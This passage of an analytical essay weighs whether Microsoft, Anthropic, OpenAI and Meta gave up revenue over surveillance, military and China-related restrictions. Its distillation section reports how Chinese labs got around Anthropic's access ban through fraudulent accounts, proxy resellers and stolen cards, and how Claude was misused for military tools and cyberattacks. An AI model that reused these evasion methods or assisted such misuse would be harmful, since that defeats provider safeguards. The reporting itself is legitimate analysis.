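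On August 6 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a much more specific accusation: that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The project followed a 2021 meeting between the unit's commander and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The project's informal motto was "A million calls an hour", according to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of the Guardian's follow-up. Sources said the archive held up to 8,000 terabytes in a data center in the Netherlands. Leaked documents showed 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data there, but The Decoder notes that it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200. Microsoft says that Nadella did not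 know what kind of data the unit planned to store.

Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling nine days after the article. On September 25 it disabled some of the defense ministry's subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services. Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had not opened any of the ministry's files, because it promises customers privacy. Investigators instead looked at Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages. They found evidence about storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's account. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain.

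Microsoft was enforcing its standard terms, which already banned mass surveillance of civilians. Smith said the company had insisted on this principle for more than two decades. The restriction cost it no revenue for several years because it didn't know, or didn't ask, what the customer was storing. A cloud company that refuses to read its customers' data can enforce such a rule only when billing records look unusual or someone reports a violation.

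Microsoft kept most of its business with the ministry. Its final account of the affair, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, confirms that it still provides the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation, and helps protect Israel against cyberattacks. Mednick and Burke, in *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, quote an Israeli security official who said the decision would not damage the military's operational capabilities. Hossam Nasr, an organizer of the protest group No Azure for Apartheid, called the decision an unprecedented win but said Microsoft had disabled only a few services for one unit and left the vast majority of the contract intact.

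Unit 8200 had probably emptied the storage about seven weeks before Microsoft disabled it. The unit appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and intelligence sources told the Guardian that it planned to put the data on Amazon Web Services. Amazon and the Israeli military did not respond to the newspaper's questions. If the sources are right, the surveillance continued with another supplier. Amazon, which still refused to let police compare faces with Rekognition, may have gained the business.

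The forgone revenue was small. At a typical list price of about 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing 8,000 terabytes costs $160,000 a month, or $1.9 million a year. The AI services would add to that, and Microsoft's discounts would reduce it. Palestina Komitee's *The Israeli military is one of Microsoft’s top AI customers*, a repost of an investigation based on leaked documents, reports that the company gave major discounts to win Israeli military work. But in 2021 Microsoft reportedly expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars.

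All of Microsoft's business with the ministry was worth more than the unit's storage, but it was still small next to the company's revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year. One three-year contract from 2021 was worth $133 million, according to versions of the AP investigation in the Daily Herald and on AI for Less Suffering. That is $44 million a year, or 0.016% of that revenue. *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza war* (Shehadi, 2026) reports another contract, signed in 2024 for $125 million, though Microsoft did not confirm which services it covers.

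Some of that larger business is now at risk. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the ministry's contract comes up for renewal at the end of 2026 and that both sides want to continue on a smaller scale. It estimates that Israeli defense units have moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft with mostly simple products such as office software. If the 2024 contract also runs for three years and Microsoft loses half of that business, it will lose about $21 million a year, roughly ten times the value of the storage it cut off.

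The refusal would account for only part of that loss. The Israeli government had been urging public bodies to switch to Amazon and Google since the two companies won Project Nimbus in 2021, although the defense ministry was slow to do so. Microsoft was therefore already losing this market before the dispute with Unit 8200, which probably sped up the loss. Microsoft was also freer to act because, without a Nimbus contract, it had not accepted the terms that bar Amazon and Google from cutting off Israeli government bodies.

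Staff had been protesting for more than a year before the decision. Microsoft fired Nasr in October 2024, after he helped organize a vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Protesters interrupted its developer conference in May 2025 and occupied Smith's office that August, and by late September more than a dozen employees had been fired or arrested. Investors were also pressing the company. But the May review, which Microsoft said it had begun partly because of employees' concerns, did not change the contract. The company acted only when journalists supplied details that it could check against its own records. The protests probably explain why it took the article so seriously, since without pressure from employees and investors it might have issued another denial.

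European law may also have influenced Microsoft's decision. The archive was stored in the Netherlands, and Globes reports that the company feared legal and regulatory trouble in Europe over how Israeli units were using its services. A company worried only about that risk would also have cut off the unit, so the decision is weak evidence that Microsoft is committed to the principle.

Microsoft's later conduct is more convincing. It kept investigating after press coverage declined, and looked into other Israeli units. Globes reported that the head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after an inquiry into whether local managers had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems, and that several other managers left too. Microsoft also says it is tightening its reviews of national security contracts before signing them, and it has given employees a way to report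 concerns anonymously. These changes could lose it future sales in countries where no newspaper is investigating its work. But Microsoft was still under pressure in December 2025, when shareholders, including Norway's sovereign wealth fund, voted on whether to demand a report on its human rights risks.

### Anthropic's limits on law enforcement

Anthropic restricted police use of its models without being prompted by a scandal, and the public learned of its refusals because government officials complained. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which ConductAtlas dates to November 12, 2026, forbids customers to let its models make or recommend policing and court decisions, such as whom to investigate, arrest, prosecute or sentence. It also forbids tracking people without their consent through their location, biometrics, communications or associations, and the ban extends to "facial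 recognition, battlefield management, predictive policing, or monitoring in law enforcement investigations". Customers may not build such tools for others either, which affects contractors who supply the police.

Police forces can still be customers and use Claude for other work, such as legal research or analyzing anonymized data. But the usage restrictions rule out most of what an agency whose main job is investigation would want to buy.

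Anthropic can also relax its rules for a government agency by signing a contract that adapts them to the agency's mission and legal powers if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. Outsiders usually can't read these contracts, and the published policy shows only what ordinary customers may do. Anthropic insisted on keeping a ban on mass domestic surveillance in its military contracts, and that ban became one of the two main issues in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

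The restrictions are older than the current text. In *Usage policy update* (2025), published that August, Anthropic rewrote its law enforcement section because a list of exceptions for office and analytical tools had made the rules hard to follow. It said the new wording allowed the same uses as before and still prohibited surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring.

The new wording took effect on September 15. Two days later, *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic had recently turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies, according to two senior officials. The contractors wanted an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic's rules also limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could do with Claude. The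 officials said this had deepened hostility to the company inside the Trump administration, and one objected that Anthropic was passing moral judgment on how police agencies do their jobs.

The refusals inconvenienced the contractors. In some cases Claude, which they used through Amazon's government cloud, was the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work, so they could not simply switch to a competitor. Anthropic was therefore turning down customers in a market where it was ahead, whereas IBM had left a market where it was weak and Microsoft had already lost the main Israeli contract to Amazon and Google.

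Nobody has published a figure for the lost sales, but they were probably small in 2025. Anthropic had just agreed to supply federal agencies for $1, so its direct sales to them brought in almost nothing, and the revenue at stake was contractors' spending on Claude. But the market was growing quickly. Congress gave ICE about $75 billion in extra funding that July to spend over roughly four years. If ICE and its contractors had spent 0.1% of that on Claude, Anthropic would have earned about $19 million a year, or 0.4% of the $5 billion run-rate revenue it reported that summer.

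The political damage was larger and easier to foresee. Anthropic had already angered the administration by opposing a bill to stop states from regulating AI, and it was courting officials in Washington when it turned the contractors down. It did not advertise the refusals and declined to comment when Albergotti asked about them. The publicity benefit in B was therefore close to zero when Anthropic decided, although the company may have expected the policy to please its staff. An indifferent company would probably have granted the exception rather than risk angering the administration further for so little public benefit. This makes the episode better evidence of commitment than the facial recognition bans or Microsoft's decision, even though the sums were modest.

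That judgment relies on two anonymous officials who were hostile to Anthropic, named no contractor and gave no contract value. They also suspected the company of enforcing its policy selectively for political reasons, and complained that it never defined "domestic surveillance". Albergotti notes that Anthropic's position had long been in effect, which makes it less likely that the company invented the rule to obstruct this administration. It could still have applied the rule more strictly than before, and only its dealings with earlier customers would show whether it did.

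Part of the policy also costs Anthropic little because the law already restricts the same uses. Its ban on inferring people's race, political opinions or trade union membership from biometric data closely follows the wording of the European Union's AI Act. But Anthropic's rules went further than American law, which permits much of the monitoring that the contractors wanted. OpenAI prohibited only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which Albergotti took to imply that police could use its models for legal surveillance. Under that wording, OpenAI could accept work that Anthropic had refused once its own models were cleared for it.

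## OpenAI and Meta drop their bans on military use

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy ruled out almost all military customers. It prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. Under the version that replaced it that day, customers still could not harm people or "develop or use weapons", but OpenAI had removed the words "military and warfare". An army that used ChatGPT to process procurement orders would have broken the old policy but could comply with the new one.

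### The deletion

OpenAI did not announce the change. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) still describes that day's revision only as making the rules clearer and adding guidance for particular services. The Intercept revealed the deletion two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). According to Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, few people had noticed it before then.

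Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, first said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, such as "Don't harm others". He declined to say whether that principle excluded all military use. He later gave a more specific reason by email, saying that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a fuller statement carried by Army Technology, the company said it had not been clear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed such projects. That may well be true, but OpenAI removed the whole category when it could have solved the problem with an exception for cyber defense.

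Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the narrower ban let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not help develop weapons. She thought it would be disingenuous to contribute to a warfighting platform while claiming no involvement in weapons, since a weapon depends on the command systems around it. OpenAI's later military contracts depend on this distinction between supporting military operations and developing weapons.

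### What the ban had cost

In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a defense technology start-up, on AI for "national security missions", according to Newsio's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract* (2025). On June 16, 2025, the Pentagon announced its first agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon said OpenAI would build prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", while OpenAI wrote about health care for service members, data on purchasing, and cyber defense. Contract papers that a lawsuit later forced the Pentagon to release are closer to the Pentagon's version. They call for tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). In Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M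 win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), an OpenAI official said the company's ban on developing or using weapons still applied.

The Pentagon has committed very little of the $200 million, according to public records. It obligated just under $2 million at the start, and HigherGov's copy of the procurement record still showed $2.0 million when the government last modified the record on March 31, 2026. By then, amendments had extended the agreement by a year and raised its potential value by one dollar.

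OpenAI earned more from US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, which paid it $3.5 million for training on AI platforms. This was the company's largest public payout from the federal government, according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*. Together the two sums come to $5.5 million, or 0.055% of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI claimed in June 2025. The true total may be higher, because the Pentagon buys much of its AI through a type of agreement that doesn't have to be disclosed on the main federal spending website. But even ten times as much would be about half a percent of OpenAI's revenue.

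The ban probably cost OpenAI less than $5.5 million a year while it was in force. The models were weaker then, and the Pentagon was still deciding whether to trust them. It set up a task force in mid-2023 to assess generative AI and did not give it qualified approval until December 2024, according to Breaking Defense. Some military users were also ignoring the ban. The Intercept found custom versions of ChatGPT that US military personnel appeared to be using for paperwork, and in 2023 OpenAI would not tell the outlet whether it planned to enforce the ban. Others could buy OpenAI's models from Microsoft, a major defense contractor.

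OpenAI may have cared more about its position in a growing market than about these early sales. In August 2025 it offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each, according to the government's purchasing agency (GSA 2025). A year later it cut the license fee to zero, from a normal price of $15 per user per month, and halved its usage charges. More than a million government employees already had access. At list price, their licenses would cost at least $180 million a year, close to the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement. Many agencies would never have paid that much, but a company that gives its product away on this scale expects to gain something later, such as bigger orders or political support in Washington. Keeping the military ban would have put part of that future business at risk. In the earlier inequality, c was near zero in 2023 but about to rise, and OpenAI removed the ban before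 it cost the company much.

### The classified agreement of February 2026

OpenAI reached its next agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, 2026, allowing the military to use its models on classified networks. The department was then expelling Anthropic for insisting that its contract ban domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it had held back from classified work until its safeguards were ready, although Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed".

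After weeks of negotiation, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed in writing on February 6 to an expanded version of the 2025 contract, as Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The copy the Pentagon released calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom turns down a military request. OpenAI says this was a Pentagon draft and that it had the language removed before signing. A government lawyer first confirmed that the released copy was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI. If OpenAI's account is right, it rejected a term in private, when it could expect no publicity for doing so. That would be modest evidence of commitment, since the Pentagon gave way and OpenAI lost nothing.

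OpenAI published some of the February 27 terms the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The military may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", or make other high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a person. When intelligence work involves private information, the military must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, and with several surveillance laws and directives. It may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, or for domestic law enforcement except where the law allows the military to take part.

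Critics quickly found a gap in the surveillance terms. Government agencies can buy Americans' personal data from brokers, and AI can combine records of a person's location, finances and web searches into a detailed picture of their life. Legal experts told Fortune (2026) that the law on this large-scale analysis was unclear. A contract that bans only illegal surveillance might therefore permit such analysis. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar.

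On March 2 OpenAI and the Pentagon added two clauses to their agreement. The first bars the military from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second clarifies that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with commercially bought personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services under the agreement. Altman said those agencies would need "a follow-on modification", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The assurance did not cover Cyber Command, whose training contract was active at the time. Cyber Command is a military command rather than an intelligence agency, but its commander has often led the NSA as well. Paul Nakasone, who held both posts, now sits on OpenAI's board.

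### Whether the terms go beyond the law

OpenAI argues that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. The agreement includes Anthropic's two prohibitions, on mass domestic surveillance and on autonomous weapons, and adds a third on high-stakes automated decisions. But OpenAI's main argument is that it keeps control over the software. The models run only in the cloud, with filters and monitoring programs that OpenAI operates and can change at its own discretion. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances help oversee the work. OpenAI says these arrangements let it check for violations itself, whereas other developers have relaxed their safeguards and rely on written policies. It also says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

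Critics reply that the written terms mostly restate the law, which already leaves the military a lot of freedom. *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the dispute, argues that the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons have wide loopholes and that the Pentagon can change many of those rules whenever it likes. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The post replies that contracts do not usually work that way and that a court probably wouldn't interpret this one as OpenAI does.

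The published wording on weapons partly supports OpenAI but largely supports the critics. It cites a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 25, 2023, but only in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control mentions "Department policy" with no date, and the Pentagon writes that policy. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control in some situation, and no law or regulation required it, the military could argue that the restriction no longer applied there.

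They were also right about surveillance until March 2. The added clauses go further than the law by forbidding deliberate tracking with commercial data that an agency could otherwise buy legally. But both clauses depend on intent, so a program that collected Americans' data while looking for foreigners might not count as intentional surveillance of Americans.

The technical safeguards could matter more than the wording, but outsiders know little about them. Cloud-only access makes it hard to put a model inside a drone that must operate without a data link, but a model in a data center could still help choose targets for other systems to strike. OpenAI's ability to spot violations depends on what it can see on classified networks. In its July 2026 principles for national security work, OpenAI accepts that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings.

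The released contract has a "System Oversight" section, which the government blacked out completely. The contract also allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. The Intercept found no oversight section in the papers it received on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified agreements, so the comparison is weak evidence. If the reports about Google's agreement are accurate, OpenAI kept more control, because Google must help adjust its filters when the government asks.

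Terminating the contract is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because OpenAI had just watched the Pentagon punish Anthropic for refusing terms and could expect similar treatment if it ended the contract over a violation. OpenAI may also have signed because of that threat, so its signature is poor evidence that it was indifferent. It told the government that it opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and it asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms.

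### Employees object

While the Pentagon was negotiating with OpenAI and Google, employees of both companies signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "continue to refuse" to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports. More than 200 people had signed by February 27, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by March 10, according to Fortune (2026). Some employees, acting in a personal capacity, also signed a court filing in support of Anthropic.

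Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics operations teams at OpenAI since November 2024 (Oreskovic, 2026), resigned on March 7. She wrote that AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got". The Decoder (2026) later added a correction that, contrary to what some headlines implied, she was not a researcher and had not run the robotics division.

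OpenAI signed the agreement despite the letter, but the criticism probably helped produce the March 2 clauses. The company amended the contract within three days of signing it, while its researchers were questioning the wording and some users were leaving ChatGPT for Anthropic's Claude. B in the earlier inequality was unusually high that weekend. The amendment improved the terms, but it is weak evidence about OpenAI's values, because a company with no objection to surveillance would also have had good reason to ask for the same clauses.

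### What the quiet deletion does to later promises

In July 2026, OpenAI released its national security principles after consulting staff and an outside expert, David Kris. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that the principles apply to the Pentagon agreement and are consistent with its restrictions. They rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of force without "appropriate human judgment", but not offensive operations or targeting.

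They also explain what OpenAI means by human judgment. A person does not have to approve "every discrete system action", as long as people decide in advance what type of target a system may engage, where, for how long and under what constraints. A weapon that picked out and attacked individual targets within those limits might meet this standard, although OpenAI says such systems require heightened scrutiny. Most people who read in February that OpenAI's technology would not "direct autonomous weapons systems" would have expected a stricter rule.

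The current usage policy, effective since November 20, 2026, bans the development, procurement or use of weapons and now names conventional weapons. Customers also need OpenAI's approval for any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use. But the company may grant particular partners exceptions to some of its restrictions, on written terms that outsiders may never see. OpenAI can therefore decide which military work to accept, whereas its 2023 policy excluded the military as a class of customer.

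The 2024 deletion makes these later promises less informative, partly because of how OpenAI carried it out. A public promise constrains a company only if people notice when the company breaks it. OpenAI removed its ban in a general rewrite, said the rewrite was meant to add clarity, and would have avoided embarrassment if a reporter hadn't compared the two versions. Since then, outsiders have had less reason to assume that a restriction still applies just because OpenAI hasn't announced its removal.

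The surveillance promise of 2026 is better protected in that far more people know about it. But the public cannot read the full contract that contains it. The Intercept had to sue to get even a redacted version, which it published more than six months after the signing. The contract's restrictions bind the Pentagon, but OpenAI and the Pentagon can agree to waive them at any time. OpenAI says in its principles that its implementation of them may evolve and that it will communicate changes directly, but it does not promise there to tell the public before a contract changes.

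### Meta's exception for Llama

Meta also prohibited uses of its Llama AI models including military purposes, warfare and espionage, under the acceptable use policy attached to their license. On November 4, 2024, Meta announced an exception for US agencies working on defense and for their contractors. More than a dozen organizations received access, including Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen Hamilton and Palantir, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024). Meta reportedly extended the exception the same month to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the closest US intelligence allies (Assaad, *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software*, 2024). Unlike OpenAI, Meta announced the change and kept the ban for everyone else.

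Three days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers were using Llama. Meta must have planned the exception before then, since it can hardly have recruited a dozen agencies and contractors in three days. But the report gave Meta a reason to publicize its work for the American side. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, connects the decision to the political debate over whether companies should release powerful models openly. If American defense agencies relied on Llama, officials would have a reason to oppose restrictions on models like it.

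The ban had cost Meta almost nothing in direct sales, because developers can use Llama for free. If Lockheed Martin had wanted the model in 2023 and obeyed the license, Meta would have lost a user but no license fee. Any significant loss was indirect, such as fewer engineers building on Llama or less goodwill in Washington. The ban and its removal are therefore weak evidence of whether Meta would lose money for a principle.

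Meta also had little means of enforcing the ban. Anyone can copy and distribute the models, as Deccan Herald points out, and a user can run them on private computers without sending Meta any data. Meta therefore cannot see how the models are used, disable the account of a user who evades its filters, or withdraw a downloaded copy. It could sue for breach of the license if it learned of a violation, but a lawsuit is unlikely to stop a Chinese military laboratory. Before the exception, the ban mainly restrained American contractors who respected the license, while the Chinese researchers went ahead anyway. OpenAI can block connections from China to the models on its own or its partners' servers, but it has no such control over the open-weight models it released for download in August 2025.

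## Cutting off Chinese-controlled companies

A developer that blocks connections from China can still serve Chinese companies, because many have subsidiaries in places like Singapore and London. On September 4, 2025, Anthropic changed its terms of service to exclude those subsidiaries too. People at the company have put the lost revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars, but they have not explained how they arrived at that figure. It is far more than Amazon or Microsoft probably lost by refusing surveillance customers.

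### The ownership test

Anthropic already refused to sell to companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extends the ban to any organization controlled, through its ownership, from a place where Anthropic does not offer its products, wherever the organization operates. That includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a place. The announcement names only China, but its wording covers every unsupported region.

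Anthropic's test depends on where the parent company has its headquarters, whatever the nationality of its shareholders. ByteDance, which created TikTok, has said that global investors own about 60% of it. But its headquarters are in Beijing, so a wholly owned ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore fails the test. A Singapore company owned by a Chinese citizen might pass, since its owner is a person rather than a company headquartered in China. Anthropic gives the 50% threshold only as one example of control, so it could also refuse a company with a smaller Chinese stake.

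Chains of ownership are harder to judge. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a Cayman Islands holding company, which owns 80% of a London start-up. Multiplying the stakes gives the Beijing company 48% of the start-up, just under the threshold. But the Beijing company controls the start-up through the holding company, and the start-up would count as majority-owned under the US Treasury's similar rule for sanctioned owners. Anthropic did not say in its announcement which method it uses.

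The announcement also does not mention cloud resellers. But The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that the ban covers more than direct customers and could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

Anthropic's main argument was about security. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their managers want, so a tool that a subsidiary builds with Claude could end up serving the Chinese military. Anthropic also warned that these customers could use distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, to improve their own AI and compete with American technology companies. Anthropic is one of those companies, so it was openly giving a commercial reason too.

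The rule was consistent with the public position of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had been calling for technology sanctions on China for months, particularly after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek surprised Silicon Valley with an advanced model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

### How OpenAI and Google block China

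OpenAI limited sales to China a year before Anthropic did, although Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's restriction the first by a US AI company. China was never on OpenAI's list of supported countries, but many Chinese developers connected to its models anyway. In June 2024 OpenAI warned them that it would block traffic from unsupported regions starting July 9. Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies quickly offered to move the affected developers to their own models. Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models to business customers in China through Azure.

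Blocking users by location is easy because software can check where a connection comes from. But a user in China can route the connection through another country, and the block doesn't cover a Chinese company's office in Singapore. An ownership test excludes that office, but the developer has to find out who owns each customer, and some customers will lie.

OpenAI and Google still leave mainland China off their lists of supported countries, but neither is known to have adopted an ownership test. The best-known product to lose Claude under Anthropic's rule is Trae, ByteDance's coding assistant. Trae removed Claude from its international version in November 2025 but kept offering models from OpenAI and Google, so Anthropic lost a customer to its closest competitors.

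### The claimed cost

An unnamed Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the company's rule cutting off Chinese-controlled companies would reduce revenue by "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", Semafor reported on September 5, 2025. Almost six months later, when Anthropic was resisting the Pentagon's demand for an "any lawful use" clause, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company had chosen "to forgo several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

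Neither of them gave a period, so the sums could be a year's sales, the total lost up to that date, or a forecast. Neither said whether the figure included a cloud reseller's share, or how Anthropic estimated what its former customers would have bought. The second description also differs from the rule, under which Anthropic would refuse a Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore even if it had no connection to the Party. Amodei was trying to show officials that Anthropic put the country's interests ahead of its own, so he had a reason to choose a large number and an unsympathetic description of the customers.

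To turn these phrases into percentages, we take "low hundreds of millions" to mean $100 million to $300 million and "several hundred million" to mean $300 million to $700 million. Anthropic reported run-rate revenue of $5 billion in August 2025 and $14 billion in February 2026. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) lists actual revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026, which annualizes to $19.2 billion.

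| Date of the claim | What the figure might mean | Revenue for comparison | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Sales lost per year | $5 billion run rate | 2% to 6% |
| February 2026 | Sales lost per year | $14 billion run rate | 2% to 5% |
| February 2026 | Sales lost per year | $19.2 billion, four times first-quarter revenue | 2% to 4% |
| February 2026 | All sales lost since September | About $4.5 billion earned in that time | 7% to 16% |

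The result in the last row relies on a rough revenue estimate, which assumes an average run rate of $9.5 billion over 25 weeks. The result also looks too high, since it would mean that the executive had badly underestimated the loss. If both figures are annual, the share lost stayed about the same while the company nearly tripled in size. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic updated its first estimate to allow for growth.

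*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) lists in detail what Anthropic's S-1 of October 2026 discloses about China, from chip supplies to cyberattacks. The list includes no estimate of the sales Anthropic has lost by choosing to apply its ownership rule. The filing does warn that future US rules could shrink Anthropic's market by stopping it from serving customers with links to China.

The annual loss may now be much larger than Amodei's figure. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, if Chinese-controlled companies would still have brought in 2% to 6% of revenue, Anthropic is giving up $1.3 billion to $4 billion a year. This estimate is probably too high, because good Chinese models have become cheap and some of these customers would have switched to them anyway.

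In the spring of 2026, Anthropic spent an average of 48 cents on compute per dollar of revenue. At that rate, refusing $300 million of sales reduced profit by $156 million. The loss in 2025 may have been smaller, because Anthropic could give some of the capacity it took from Chinese-controlled customers to others who were waiting for it. Capacity was so short that Anthropic introduced weekly limits for heavy users of Claude Code, its coding tool, a week before it announced the ownership rule.

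### Distillation and evasion

Anthropic had a financial interest in making distillation harder, because a competitor that copies Claude's abilities can sell them for less. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published three days before Amodei's statement, accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude on an industrial scale. They had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of those exchanges. The laboratories bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude to people Anthropic will not serve. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers, which made the copying harder to spot.

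In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). That is more than nine times the February total for three laboratories. The methods included stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys, and some laboratories bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers. Some also secretly passed their own customers' prompts to Claude and presented the answers as their own model's work. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports that this exposed sensitive military and government data to Anthropic.

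Uses other than distillation also got past the ban. Military researchers in China had used Claude to write 16 tools, aimed at Taiwan, for suppressing air defenses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. Zhou also notes the S-1's account of a hacking group that Anthropic says the Chinese state supported. In September 2025, the month of the ownership rule, Anthropic found that the group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases.

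Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which wants the US government to restrict its Chinese competitors. But in an advisory of September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency and other US agencies similarly accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). EconoTimes adds that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

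By a rough calculation, Anthropic would want to refuse these customers even if it cared only about money. For the models Alibaba was copying, Anthropic charged about $5 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $25 per million tokens of output. If each exchange used 1,000 tokens of each, Alibaba paid 3 cents per exchange, and its 151 million exchanges brought in about $4.5 million. With ten times as much input and twice as much output, the total would be about $15 million. If the copying helped a competitor take even 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic would lose $33 million, more than twice the higher estimate.

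Concern about distillation cannot fully explain why the rule covers all Chinese-controlled companies. Anthropic's terms already barred customers from training competing models on Claude's answers, and most Chinese-controlled companies do not build such models. Anthropic could have refused a few dozen AI laboratories and their parent companies and kept the rest of the business. But any Chinese-owned customer could pass Claude's answers to a laboratory, and the broader rule lets Anthropic refuse that customer without proving that it did.

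The distillation campaigns show that Chinese companies gained access to Claude despite the rule, although the campaigns might have been larger without it. Evasion also makes the claimed cost less certain, because customers who return through resellers still pay Anthropic. Customers that Anthropic caught breaking its rules brought in $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If Chinese-controlled companies accounted for a tenth of that, Anthropic earned $170 million to $230 million from customers it had officially refused, as much as the executive said the rule would cost.

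### Legal risk and goodwill in Washington

Anthropic's ownership rule reduced its legal risk, because a company that excludes Chinese-controlled customers altogether has less to explain to regulators. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 limits the data that American companies may give to partners, suppliers and investors with certain links to China, according to Zhou's summary of the S-1. US export controls may also cover some of Anthropic's models. The company told investors that its compliance measures had not always worked and that it had voluntarily reported some violations.

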